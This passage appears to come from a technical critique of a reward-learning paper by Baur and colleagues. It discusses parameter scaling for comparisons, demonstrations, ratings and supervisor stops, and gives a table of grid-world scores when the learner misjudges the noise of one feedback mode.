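- **Stops:** The strictness λ was a constant divided by a typical accumulated loss. One appendix gives the constant as 1 and another as 2.

Baur and colleagues say a learner could infer these parameters under suitable priors. They list the cutpoints among the learned parameters, but the printed algorithm updates only the reward and Q-value networks.

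The simulator applies β = 5 to a segment's average reward per step and β = 10 to Q-values, so the difference does not mean that people were twice as careful in demonstrations. The paper writes the learner's likelihood in terms of a segment's total reward. For a ten-step segment, β = 5 on average reward is equivalent to β = 0.5 on total reward, so a developer who used 5 in that likelihood without converting it would get the ratio between the two values wrong by a factor of ten.

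Knowing the simulator's parameters also fixes the scale of the learned reward, because β and λ are defined per unit of the true reward. With real people, a developer would have to estimate the ratios between these parameters and choose a unit of reward.

The method also weights the modes implicitly. The printed objective averages the log-likelihood within each mode, whereas a joint likelihood would sum it over all the answers. In the grids, one demonstration therefore counts as much as all 256 stops together. The hyperparameter search for the equal-budget test includes a switch for importance weighting, so some runs may have used different weights.

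#### Misjudging one mode at a time

Baur and colleagues also made the simulated feedback much noisier than the learner assumed. They lowered the true β from 5 to 0.01 for comparisons and from 10 to 0.1 for demonstrations, added noise to the ratings, and made the supervisor less likely to stop the agent. The table shows the scores for the full set of feedback, except for the last row, which is a baseline with only comparisons and ratings, both modelled correctly.

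| Mode whose noise the learner misjudged | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| None, comparisons and ratings only | 91.9 | 82.3 | 90.0 |

At β = 0.01, comparisons are almost random. In the pooled formula, a mode with β near zero pulls the weights towards zero, most strongly for the features it covers best. The other modes mostly offset this, and the score fell by at most ten points.

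A misjudged demonstration did much more damage. On all three grids, the full set with a misjudged demonstration scored lower than comparisons and ratings alone. The difference is clearest on the grid with a cliff, where the score was 38.1 with a standard error of 13.3. Noisy data alone cannot explain this, because a learner given the demonstration's true β would have put little weight on it. Two likely reasons are the high β the learner assumed for demonstrations and the large weight the averaged objective gives to a single demonstration.
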